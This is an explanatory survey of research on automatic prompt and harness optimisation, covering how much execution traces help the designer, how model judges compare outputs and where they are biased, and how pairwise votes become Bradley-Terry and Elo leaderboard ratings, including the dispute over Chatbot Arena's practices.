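If the written criticism in TextGrad and similar methods works like a gradient in neural network training, criticism based on wrong answers should push a prompt in the wrong direction. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with made-up operators.

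In some searches, the designer's feedback contained wrong answers in place of the correct ones. Test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three datasets. Giving the designer no answers significantly lowered accuracy on the puzzles, but only in searches where each new prompt automatically replaced the old one. Even after 100 rounds with the same wrong answers, the prompts did not teach the model to reproduce them.

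Some of the non-significant results are much weaker evidence than others. Melcer and colleagues ran 30 searches per condition when new prompts replaced old ones automatically, but only five when they tested several new prompts and kept the best. If wrong answers had lowered accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect, each comparison would have detected it 79% of the time with 30 searches and 12% of the time with five. The smaller experiments therefore provide very little evidence, and even the larger ones could have missed a moderate loss. In an exploratory test with five searches, wrong answers did hurt when the search also used them to choose between prompts, but only in arithmetic and only just below the threshold for significance.

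Melcer and colleagues think the designer mostly writes general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep the answer short enough to finish. Such advice does not depend on the correct answer to any particular question. Xu and colleagues' theory is that biased feedback can make a learner permanently discard the truth. These prompts avoided this problem, apparently because the designer made so little use of the answers.

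Their best prompt for the puzzles improved accuracy through a false rule. In this variant, a critic model judged the answers without seeing the solutions. It claimed that one puzzle had a definite solution for all three characters, although the status of one could not be determined. The designer turned this into a rule that the puzzles always have definite answers and that the agent should never settle for "unknown" early. Accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely correct and the model had used it too often. Someone reading the log would have seen a plausible diagnosis followed by a better score, and could easily have concluded that the diagnosis was right.

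The experiment shows that a designer can improve a prompt without using much of the detail in its feedback. It doesn't show that traces are useless, because the designer still saw the questions and the model's answers.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Dumitrescu and colleagues explain their results by what the designer already knows. GPT-5 has probably seen many tasks like those in the public benchmarks, so it can write useful advice without seeing a single failure. In the EMHO experiments, too, a strong model could do a good deal without traces. Claude Opus 5 rewrote the initial harness once, after seeing only the harness and some example tasks:

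| | Initial harness | One rewrite without traces | EMHO, ten iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 54.7% and 66.0% | 67.7% | 67.3% and 75.3% |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 23.9% and 26.4% | 27.8% | 44.2% and 39.4% |

Where two figures are given, the first is for the search tasks and the second for the held-out tasks. The rewrite achieved a good part of the improvement in navigation but hardly any with the robot arm. The comparison is rough because EMHO used a different designer, had ten attempts and reports its best score on each set.

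Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Meta-Harness gained 15 points from traces on public datasets with a strong designer, Claude Opus 4.6. The losses on the business tasks also don't consistently match how proprietary the tasks are. Dumitrescu and colleagues place scheduling in the middle of their range from common to proprietary tasks, but it had by far the largest loss. The two tasks they call proprietary, insurance claims and customer routing, lost 7.6 and 4.0 points.

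If prior knowledge substitutes for traces, weaker designers should need traces more. The evidence for this is mostly the HotpotQA result. On the other three public benchmarks, GPT-4.1 mini lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points without traces, not much more than GPT-5. A stronger designer may also get more out of the same traces. With traces available, GPT-5.6 Sol raised Telecom success to 47.6%, compared with 36.75% for Claude Opus 4.7. A run of Sol without traces would be needed to tell whether it read the logs better or just knew more about designing tools.

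How the designer reads traces may matter as much as how capable it is. Dumitrescu and colleagues shortened GPT-5's instructions so that it examined the five worst failures instead of fifteen and had no guidance on noise or on tracing errors between steps. Its HoVer score fell by 7.4 points, to below its score when it saw only the average. Reading a few traces can evidently be worse than reading none if it leads the designer to patch individual cases.

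What the designer is allowed to change also makes a difference. The Telecom results cover three of the four combinations of traces and code:

| | Descriptions only | Descriptions and code |
|---|---|---|
| Without traces | not tested | 30.4% |
| With traces | 31.2% | 36.75% |

The original tools scored 29.5%. Traces without code edits and code edits without traces each added one or two points, while the two together added seven. An Airline conversation suggests why. A customer claimed to have made a booking 10 hours earlier and demanded a full refund. The edited code calculated that about 321 hours had passed and marked the booking as outside the 24-hour limit, so the agent refused. With new descriptions but the old code, the agent received only the date of the booking, believed the customer and gave the refund. A designer can learn from a trace which fact the agent needed, but this is of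 limited use if the designer can't edit the code to return that fact.

This would fit the small losses on public benchmarks, where ReAPO edited only prompts, but traces made a large difference in the scheduling task, where it also edited only prompts. The Telecom comparison is also imperfect, because the designer restricted to descriptions had to look up the traces in files, while the unrestricted one also had excerpts in its opening prompt.

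Random variation could account for some of the remaining disagreement. Testing a finished agent repeatedly shows how much its results vary between runs, but not how much they would vary if the search that designed it were repeated. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics leave out the variation between searches. Melcer and colleagues did repeat whole searches, and their experiments cost about $42,500 in model calls, which helps explain why such repetition is rare.

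Traces can also encourage overfitting, which would look like a benefit if agents were compared on the search tasks. In several EMHO runs, the search score held steady or kept rising while the held-out score levelled off or fell. To limit overfitting, *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its designer full traces from training tasks but only the average accuracy on validation tasks.

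### What the gains consist of

A harness can raise an agent's success rate by making the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, or by bringing new tasks within its reach. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first effect elicitation and the second expansion. To tell them apart, they ran agents up to 128 times per task before and after optimization with Meta-Harness. They report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows how many tasks are within the agent's reach.

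On LawBench, where the agent predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, optimizing the harness raised pass@1 by 25.1 points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the original harness had solved at least once in 64 attempts. At pass@64 the advantage was 3 points, because out of 100 tasks the new harness solved seven that the original had not and failed four that the original had solved. A larger model with the original harness was 16 points behind the smaller model with the optimized harness at pass@1, but 4 points ahead at pass@64.

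Evidence that a new harness let the agent solve new tasks was easier to find when the agent could gather information. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, the agent repeated the question in its second search and never reached the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. With the optimized harness, it followed up on the first search's results, reached the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, two optimized harnesses raised pass@128, the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 runs, from 82.5% to 88.9% and 92.1%. On the hard HotpotQA questions, however, pass@128 stayed at 70.7% with one optimized harness and rose to 73.2% with another, while a larger model with the original harness reached 78.0%.

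For someone who runs an agent once, a gain of 25 points is valuable whether or not it brings new tasks within reach. The distinction between elicitation and expansion matters more for understanding what traces contribute. Without traces, a knowledgeable designer might still guess how to make a model more reliable at something it can already do, but it seems harder to guess that the second search repeats the first, which is obvious from the log. Kim and colleagues did not run Meta-Harness without traces, so nobody yet knows whether its expansion gains depend on traces more than its elicitation gains do.

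### The ablations side by side

Differences are in percentage points or benchmark points, and compare the restricted designer with the one that had full information.

| Study | What was hidden | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, text classification | Raw traces | Median and best accuracy both 15.4 lower | Accuracy on search tasks, and short traces |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues, navigation | Traces, with edit history kept | 6.7 lower | Probably a difference of two episodes, on search tasks |
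| Ravichandran and colleagues, customer-service tools | Traces | Telecom 6.3 lower, Airline 8.8 lower, Retail 0.8 higher | One toolset per condition |
| Agrawal and colleagues, facility-support prompt | Sub-scores | About six times as many runs to reach the same score, and 3.8 lower on the test | Says nothing about traces |
| Dumitrescu and colleagues, GPT-5 on public benchmarks | Traces and results of individual tasks | 0.6 to 2.0 lower | The designer may know the benchmarks |
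| Dumitrescu and colleagues, GPT-5 on business tasks | Traces and results of individual tasks | From less than 1 to 35.0 lower | Much of the largest loss comes from a prompt worse than the original |
| Dumitrescu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini on public benchmarks | Traces and results of individual tasks | 0.2 to 29.2 lower | A large loss on only one of four benchmarks |
| Melcer and colleagues, prompts | Correct answers, replaced by wrong ones | No significant loss | Too few searches to detect moderate losses, and the model's answers stayed visible |

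## Judging work that has no correct answer

In most of the experiments so far, a program or an answer key could mark each result. Hu and colleagues pointed out that many tasks have neither. A person or a model then has to judge the output. A model judge will return a verdict on almost any output, even one it can't assess, so a designer needs evidence that the judge is reliable before using its verdicts.

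### Taste, expertise and expensive facts

People call a task subjective for at least three different reasons, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

In matters of taste, people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. If an agent writes a speech for a retirement party, some guests may enjoy the jokes while others find them disrespectful. A valid judgment has to reflect the preferences of the people the speech is for, so a panel of professional speechwriters could all agree and still be wrong about this party. Judging whether news wording is biased is also partly a matter of taste. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, note that a reader's background and beliefs affect whether a text seems biased and how strongly.

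Expert quality is different because one output really is better, even though no answer key exists. Some research proposals lead to useful results and others waste months, so a valid judgment of a proposal has to predict how the research would turn out. An experienced researcher can estimate this but can't look it up. The research group Epoch AI built a test of 11 tasks from its own work of this kind, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they held the models to the standards they expect of human staff.

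Other tasks have a correct answer that takes a lot of work to check. An engineer may ask an agent what a certain performance metric in the company's software measures. The answer is in the source code, but somebody has to find the right part and read it. A valid judgment has to reflect what the metric actually measures, and a judge who reads only the agent's answer is guessing whether it is correct. These guesses can at least be tested by fully checking a sample of the answers.

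### Four ways to ask for a judgment

The simplest thing to ask a judge for is a grade, such as a number from 1 to 5. This assumes the judge has a stable idea of what a 4 looks like. Haak and Schaer point out that a judge who grades a single text has to compare it with an imagined text at each level of the scale. Two judges may imagine different texts, so a 3 from a strict judge can mean the same as a 4 from a generous one.

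A grade can also come from a program that measures the wrong thing. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, asked coding assistants to write evaluation programs for various agents. One program graded travel itineraries by looking for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

A rubric divides the question into a checklist of criteria for the judge to apply. This makes the judge's reasons visible, but it assumes that the list covers everything important and that the points can be added up. An output can earn most of the points and still be unusable because of one serious flaw. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of Epoch's November round, in which graders marked the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, yet none of the six models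 met the standard for employees on any task.

A judge can compare the output with a reference answer that an expert has prepared. *MemeMind* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for explanations of 1,000 memes from anime, comics and games. GPT-5 drafted each reference explanation and human experts corrected it. Model judges then scored an agent's explanation on whether the agent recognised the characters, understood the story and got the joke. This approach assumes that good answers resemble the reference, so a correct explanation that the experts had not thought of may lose points. The two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave similar totals, for example 8.43 and 8.38 for the same method. This agreement is some evidence that GPT-5 is a reliable judge, but not that the references are good, because both judges used the same ones.

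The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, uses references more loosely. As the Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each piece of work with a paid professional's version and decide whether it is at least as good. The work can look completely different from the professional's and still succeed. But each new task requires paying a professional to produce a version for comparison.

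In a pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two outputs. Haak and Schaer prefer this method because choosing is easier than placing a text on a scale. The method fails when both outputs are bad, because the judge still picks one. A single choice also doesn't show how much better the chosen output is, although many choices can be combined into a rating.

### Judges that open the files

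A judge that sees only the final answer can't check whether the agent did the work it describes. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge et al., 2024) therefore gave the judge tools to run code and look things up. Zhou, Woo and colleagues note that this system is limited because people have to annotate the tasks by hand first and the verdicts are only yes or no.

Their own judge compares evaluation programs. They had built EvalAgent, a system that reads an agent's code and traces and writes a program to evaluate that agent. To find out whether EvalAgent's programs were any good, they assembled AgentEvalBench, a set of 20 agents with two versions of the user's requirements for each. No answer key lists the right way to evaluate a travel planner, so they used pairwise comparison. The judge, which they call a meta-evaluator, is Claude Opus 4.5 with tools for reading files. It opens both evaluation programs,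 their plans and the agent's traces, and names a winner or a tie on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the metrics | 30% |
| Quality and simplicity of the code | 25% |
| Fit with the user's requirements | 15% |
| Quality of the plan | 15% |
| Agreement between plan and code | 15% |

A win earns the full weight and a tie earns half. If program A wins on metrics and code, ties on requirements and loses the other two, it gets 30 + 25 + 7.5 = 62.5 points and B gets 37.5.

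Access to the files matters most for the last criterion. For an agent that gives career advice, one competing system wrote a 1,031-line plan that called for expert review on a scale from 1 to 5, but the accompanying code only checked for certain keywords. A judge that read only the plan would have given credit for a review that never happened.

Three human experts compared the same programs without knowing which system had written them. The meta-evaluator picked the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 of 40 cases. It agreed with them less often on individual criteria, matching 150 of 200 judgments and only half of those on the quality of the plan.

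The meta-evaluator's agreement with the experts in 39 of 40 cases is less impressive than it looks, because EvalAgent won most of the comparisons. In its main comparisons with this competitor, the meta-evaluator preferred EvalAgent in 35 or 36 of 40 cases, so a judge that always chose EvalAgent would have matched the experts nearly as often. On individual criteria, such a judge might have done better than the meta-evaluator, which got 150 of 200 judgments right. The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of their comparisons, which corresponds to 159 of 200. A harder test would use pairs in which each side wins about half the time.

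The verdicts were fairly stable. When run three times on the same pairs, the meta-evaluator gave the same verdict every time in 76.3% of cases, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with it in 86.6%. A useful judge needs to be stable, but stability doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

### When a pass rate and a rubric disagree

Ravichandran and colleagues, whose designer edits the tools that other agents use, also tried it on three tool servers at Netflix. These servers let agents search the company's documents, chat channels and code. The tasks were real requests from two weeks of normal use, and the designer could edit only the descriptions of the tools. Since the requests had no answer key, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the criteria and judged the results:

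1. Before any run, Luna writes success criteria based only on the user's request.
2. Luna turns the criteria into a rubric of 3 to 7 clauses.
3. After the run, Luna reads the transcript and decides whether the agent met the success criteria. This gives the pass rate.
4. In a separate call, Luna marks each clause as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and backs up any credit with an exact quotation from the transcript. The rubric score is the average over the clauses.
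5. A program checks that each quotation really occurs in the transcript and lowers the mark if it doesn't.

One request was to explain what a metric for user interface delays measures and how the software labels each delay. The rubric had three clauses: define the metric, explain how the software assigns the label, and keep the two distinct without speculating. If an answer fully meets the first and third clauses but only partly meets the second, its score is (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 83.3%.

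The table shows results on held-out tasks before and after the edits.

| | Developer tools (10 tasks) | Chat search (5 tasks) | Engineering guidance (11 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 8 |
| Rubric score | 88.3% → 80.0% | 37.7% → 36.7% | 64.7% → 69.0% |
| Reward | 90.0% → 90.0% | 22.3% → 35.1% | 77.3% → 86.4% |
| Change in number of tool calls | −24% | −29% | −33% |
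| Share of tool calls that failed | 8.5% → 7.5% | 60% → 43% | none before or after |
| Cost | $0.96 → $0.74 | $0.44 → $0.28 | $0.29 → $0.24 |

For the developer tools, the edits cut the cost by 23% and the pass rate stayed at 80%, but the rubric score fell by 8.3 points. A designer that looked only at the pass rate would miss the decline in answer quality measured by the rubric.

The unchanged pass rate is weak evidence that nothing was lost. With ten tasks, the rate can only change in steps of 10 points, and 8 passes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%. An answer can also lose part of its content and still pass.

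The rubric can show such a loss, but there is little evidence that one occurred. If every rubric had three clauses, a drop of 8.3 points over ten tasks would equal five half-marks. Five answers might each have slipped from "met" to "partly met" on one clause, or one answer might have lost nearly all its marks. Each task had only one run per version, so ordinary variation in the agent or the judge could explain the drop.

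I doubt that either number shows whether the answers were true. Luna wrote the criteria without access to the company's documents, so they can require a clear definition of the metric but can't include the correct one. The quotation check shows only that the quoted words appear in the transcript. The agent could have passed both tests with a definition copied from an outdated page.

The rubric is the better warning here because it is more sensitive and points to particular clauses. After such a drop, a designer should rerun the tasks and compare the answers clause by clause. If the missing material is something users asked for, such as how the label is assigned, the cost saving made the answers worse for them. If the answers lost only detail that nobody needed, the pass rate was the better guide.

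The reward is the least trustworthy of the three as a measure of quality. It is 1 for a passed task and up to 0.5 for a failed one, depending on the share of tool calls that did not return an error. On the chat server it rose by almost 13 points even though the agent completed no tasks.

### Order, length and self-preference

Order bias is a tendency to favour an output because of its position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when the order of two answers was swapped. Newer models still have the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two research proposals experts would prefer, and swapping the proposals' order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

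The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results, or to count a changed verdict as a tie. This removes the advantage of appearing in a particular position, but it doesn't help the judge tell which output is better. A judge that always picks the first output will be right exactly half the time after averaging. In the TASTE experiments, models with larger shifts between the two orders tended to be less accurate, even though the scores already averaged both orders.

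Length bias is a preference for longer outputs beyond what their content deserves. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) measured it by asking one model for concise or verbose answers. The model's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After a statistical correction that estimates what the judge would have decided if the lengths were equal, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

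An easier remedy is to tell the judge that length is not quality, as Zhou, Woo and colleagues did, but this can make the judge favor brevity too much. EvalAgent's programs averaged 289 lines, compared with 1,902 for the competitor that also wrote plans, and one of the five criteria rewards simple code. The human experts used the same criteria, so their agreement with the meta-evaluator can't show whether the criteria gave brevity too much weight.

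Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure without an independent standard, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own work. Epoch's staff had such a standard, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and that an early Claude model gave itself one about 25% higher. They had too little data to be sure that this was self-preference.

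Better models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more so. Common remedies are to use a judge from another model family, combine several judges, and hide who wrote what. Hiding the author helps less than it would with human judges if the model favours a familiar style even without recognising it as its own. The bias probably had little effect on the results in AgentEvalBench, because Claude models had written the programs on both sides.

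Judges can also use information they have been told to ignore, so withholding it is more reliable than asking them to disregard it. The proposals in TASTE answered questions from a prompt, and under the rubric, judges were not supposed to focus on how well each proposal did so. When both proposals answered the same prompt, the models' explanations suggest that the prompt still decided their prediction in 42% of cases. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test covered only 18 pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more correct choices.

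### How often model judges match people

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that model judges could agree with people on chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That level of agreement does not hold across other kinds of work. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) compared models with human judges on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of language tasks. The models were reliable on some tasks, but their agreement with people varied with the property they judged, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a model against people on the task at hand before using it as a judge.

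For TASTE, a much harder test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, with four researchers for each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person preferred the same one an estimated 77% of the time.

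The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the choices, and the others all scored within the range expected from guessing. Luck may explain part of the 60% too. With 92 pairs, a judge that guesses has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score just under 60%. Real models' scores are not independent, which makes such a high score by luck somewhat less likely. With longer reasoning, Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when choosing between two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when grading each one separately. Both increases suggest some real ability, and the similar scores on the two tasks suggest that choosing was hardly easier for this model than grading.

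A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The schedule supports the ten-minute estimate, since it allotted 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion to every 15 proposals. More time might improve the models' accuracy, but it might also change the experts' choices, and therefore the labels.

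### Agreement is not validity

An automated judge that agrees closely with people has learned to predict their judgments. Whether it has also learned to recognise good work depends on how often those judgments are right. The more people disagree with each other, the less often their judgments can be right.

Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree either because both are right or because both are wrong:

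a = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts choose between two labels, and each independently picks the right one with probability p, we can estimate p from how often they agree. If they agree 77% of the time, p is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match an expert's label in only 87% of cases and appear wrong in the other 13%. If they agree 53% of the time, p is about 0.62, and a perfect judge would appear only slightly better than chance.

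The assumption of independence is optimistic, because experts who trained in the same places may share a preference for fashionable methods. They would then agree more often without being right more often, and a model could score above 87% by learning that preference. Baig and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they gave models examples of earlier choices. The models often used simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher preferred.

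Across all their judgments, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before discussion. The table shows how agreement with researchers outside the discussion depended on confidence.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion helped only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researchers were strongly confident. Anthropic explains that TASTE focuses on cases where people agree, because disagreement makes the right answer unclear. This filter is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the choices between nearly equal candidates that a designer often has to make. A judge's accuracy on clear pairs is weak evidence of how well it would judge these close ones.

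Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of the disagreements. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which more time and better writing could reduce. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, which only doing the research could settle. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality. These disagreements are closer to taste, and averaging the researchers' votes would produce a compromise that may suit none of them.

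Later results can check predictions about how research will turn out without relying on the same experts. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gather citations, as a sign of how much they helped the field. This measure needs no expert judges, but it favors papers on popular topics by well-known researchers, which gather citations faster. It also exists only for proposals that someone carried out and published, so it can't show what the rejected ones would have achieved.

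## Turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking

A judge that chooses between outputs produces wins and losses, but a designer needs a ranking to decide which candidate to keep. The candidates may not all have been compared with the same opponents. Statistical models can estimate a rating for each candidate from such results, though they rely on assumptions that sometimes fail.

### What a comparison gives up

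Preferences are easier to combine across judges than grades, since a strict judge and a generous one can give different grades but still prefer the same report. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons for their public voting site because a large crowd would be unlikely to follow one grading scale. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites research in which model judges were more stable and closer to human judgments when comparing than when scoring. However, the best model on TASTE did about equally well at comparing and scoring.

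A pairwise comparison records which output a reader prefers, but not by how much. If two translations are identical except that one has a typo, perhaps 95% of readers will prefer the clean one. Two poems in very different styles may split readers evenly. Ratings based on these votes would put the translations far apart and the poems about equal, because the ratings measure how consistently people prefer one output, which can differ from how much better it is.

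Pairwise comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. If every agent in a pool became worse by the same amount, the votes between them could stay the same, so the highest-rated agent could be unusable.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each candidate i a number q_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j)))

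Two candidates with equal values each win half the time. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every q changes nothing. For a single pair, the gap is the logarithm of the odds:

q_i − q_j = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of matches that i wins. If A beats B in 70 of 100 matches, the gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Its standard error is 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), which is 0.22 for 100 matches, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.28.

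Elo points, used in chess, express the same gap on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Multiplying q by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. A therefore leads by about 147 points, with an interval of roughly 73 to 221. Even after 100 matches, A's true win rate could plausibly be as low as 60% or as high as 78%.

With more than two candidates, a program looks for the q values that make the observed results most probable. At the solution, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each candidate as it really had. Haak and Schaer use a simple procedure to get there. It works with strengths s_i = exp(q_i), starts them all at 1 and repeatedly updates each one (leaving out a tiny stabilising constant):

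s_i ← W_i / Σ_j [ n_ij / (s_i + s_j) ]

W_i is the number of matches i has won, and n_ij is the number it has played against j. In the example, A's strength becomes 70/(100/2) = 1.4 and B's becomes 0.6, which gives the correct ratio of 7 to 3 after one step. Larger pools take more steps. A candidate that has won every match would get an infinite rating, so some leaderboards add a penalty that pulls extreme ratings towards the middle.

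The model can also compare candidates that have never played each other. Suppose B beats C in 70 of 100 matches, and a fourth candidate, D, has played only C and won 75 of 100. D has a higher win rate than A, but against a weaker opponent. In the fitted model, A is 1.69 above C, while D is only 1.10 above C. A therefore leads D by about 104 Elo points, and the model predicts that A would win about 64% of matches between them.

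Chess federations calculate Elo ratings differently, by updating them after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is often 32. If A leads B by 147 points and wins, it gains 0.3 × 32, or about 10 points. If it loses, it drops about 22. Updating after each game suits players who improve or decline, but the final ratings depend on the order of the games. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) says that LMSYS replaced these updates on its voting site with a Bradley-Terry fit because it had the complete history of results and most models don't change after release. In Haak and Schaer's simulations, Bradley-Terry ratings were more accurate than Elo updates in every setup. Many leaderboards now report ratings on the Elo scale without using Elo updates.

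### How many comparisons a ranking needs

Thirty candidates form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, or 870 judgments per task if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With 100 tasks, that makes 87,000 judgments. The number of agent runs grows more slowly with the number of candidates, because one output from each candidate is enough for all its matches on a task.

| Method | Judgments per task | In both orders |
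|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 435 | 870 |
| Each new candidate against the current best | 29 | 58 |
| Each new candidate against a few well-chosen opponents | about 119 | about 238 |

Testing candidates only against the current best requires few pairings and may be enough to decide whether to replace it, but it is a poor way to rank the rest. When one side wins 95% of matches, measuring the gap in strength takes about five times as many matches as when the sides are equal, so two candidates that both lose heavily are hard to tell apart.

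The choice of opponent also affects the ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single opponent, using each of the 20 as the opponent in turn. On average, two of these rankings put only 61% of the models in the same position. A Bradley-Terry fit to all pairs matched human votes better than a fixed opponent did, with rank correlations of 96.4% and 95.0% after both were corrected for length bias.

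Matching each new model with opponents close to its estimated rating, much like a binary search, reduces the number of matches. The thirtieth model then needs 5 opponents instead of 29, and adding all 30 one at a time takes the 119 matches in the table. The rankings were nearly as good as those from comparing all pairs.

Chiang and colleagues choose whichever pair would most reduce the uncertainty. In a simulation based on real votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. It helped much less with the ratings, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

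A judge can also rank several outputs at once, and a ranked list of ten implies 45 pairwise results. In Haak and Schaer's simulation with 1,000 texts, three rounds of such lists gave a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true order. Using 12,000 separate comparisons gave 0.92 at eight times the estimated cost. The simulated judge ranked ten texts as reliably as two, but a real judge may not.

Small differences between candidates take many matches to detect with any matching method. A candidate that wins 55% of matches against another is only 35 Elo points ahead, and an 80% chance of detecting that lead requires about 780 direct matches.

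### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, which Hu and colleagues cited for subjective tasks, visitors write any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. Visitors can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Because users write the prompts, there is no fixed test for models to memorise.

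The site opened in spring 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge and fact-check a sample of the same answers. The students agreed with the users in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Most of the difference came from users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

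LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. This makes the fit simple, but it treats a tie between two excellent answers the same as a tie between two mediocre ones. Voters who choose "both are bad" do apply an absolute standard, though that standard can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes on fixed versions of models to argue that people's standards have risen.

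The project has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, which Arena says was valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026. It still uses the Bradley-Terry model, according to Arena's *FAQ*, but since November 2025 it has listed the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow for each model. A model whose interval overlaps those of four others, for example, might rank anywhere from first to fifth. Since July 2026, the site has also published early ratings from models trained to predict its users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*.

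### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Companies have a strong incentive to do well on such a prominent leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million matches and concluded that the site's practices favoured a few large companies. Arena published a reply that disputed several figures but promised some changes.

| Singh and colleagues' criticism | Arena's reply |
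|---|---|
| Some companies tested many versions in private and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. |
| Choosing the best version inflates its score. | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive. |
| Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. | The site shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, whoever made them. |
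| Training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result does not apply to the live site. |
| The site had quietly retired 205 of 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. | The site will mark retired models clearly. |

Simple arithmetic supports Arena's claim about how much luck inflates scores. At the time, the site published a privately tested model's score after 2,000 votes. Against equal opponents, that gives a standard error of about 8 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 16 points too high on average. New votes reduce this error. If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena now marks the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

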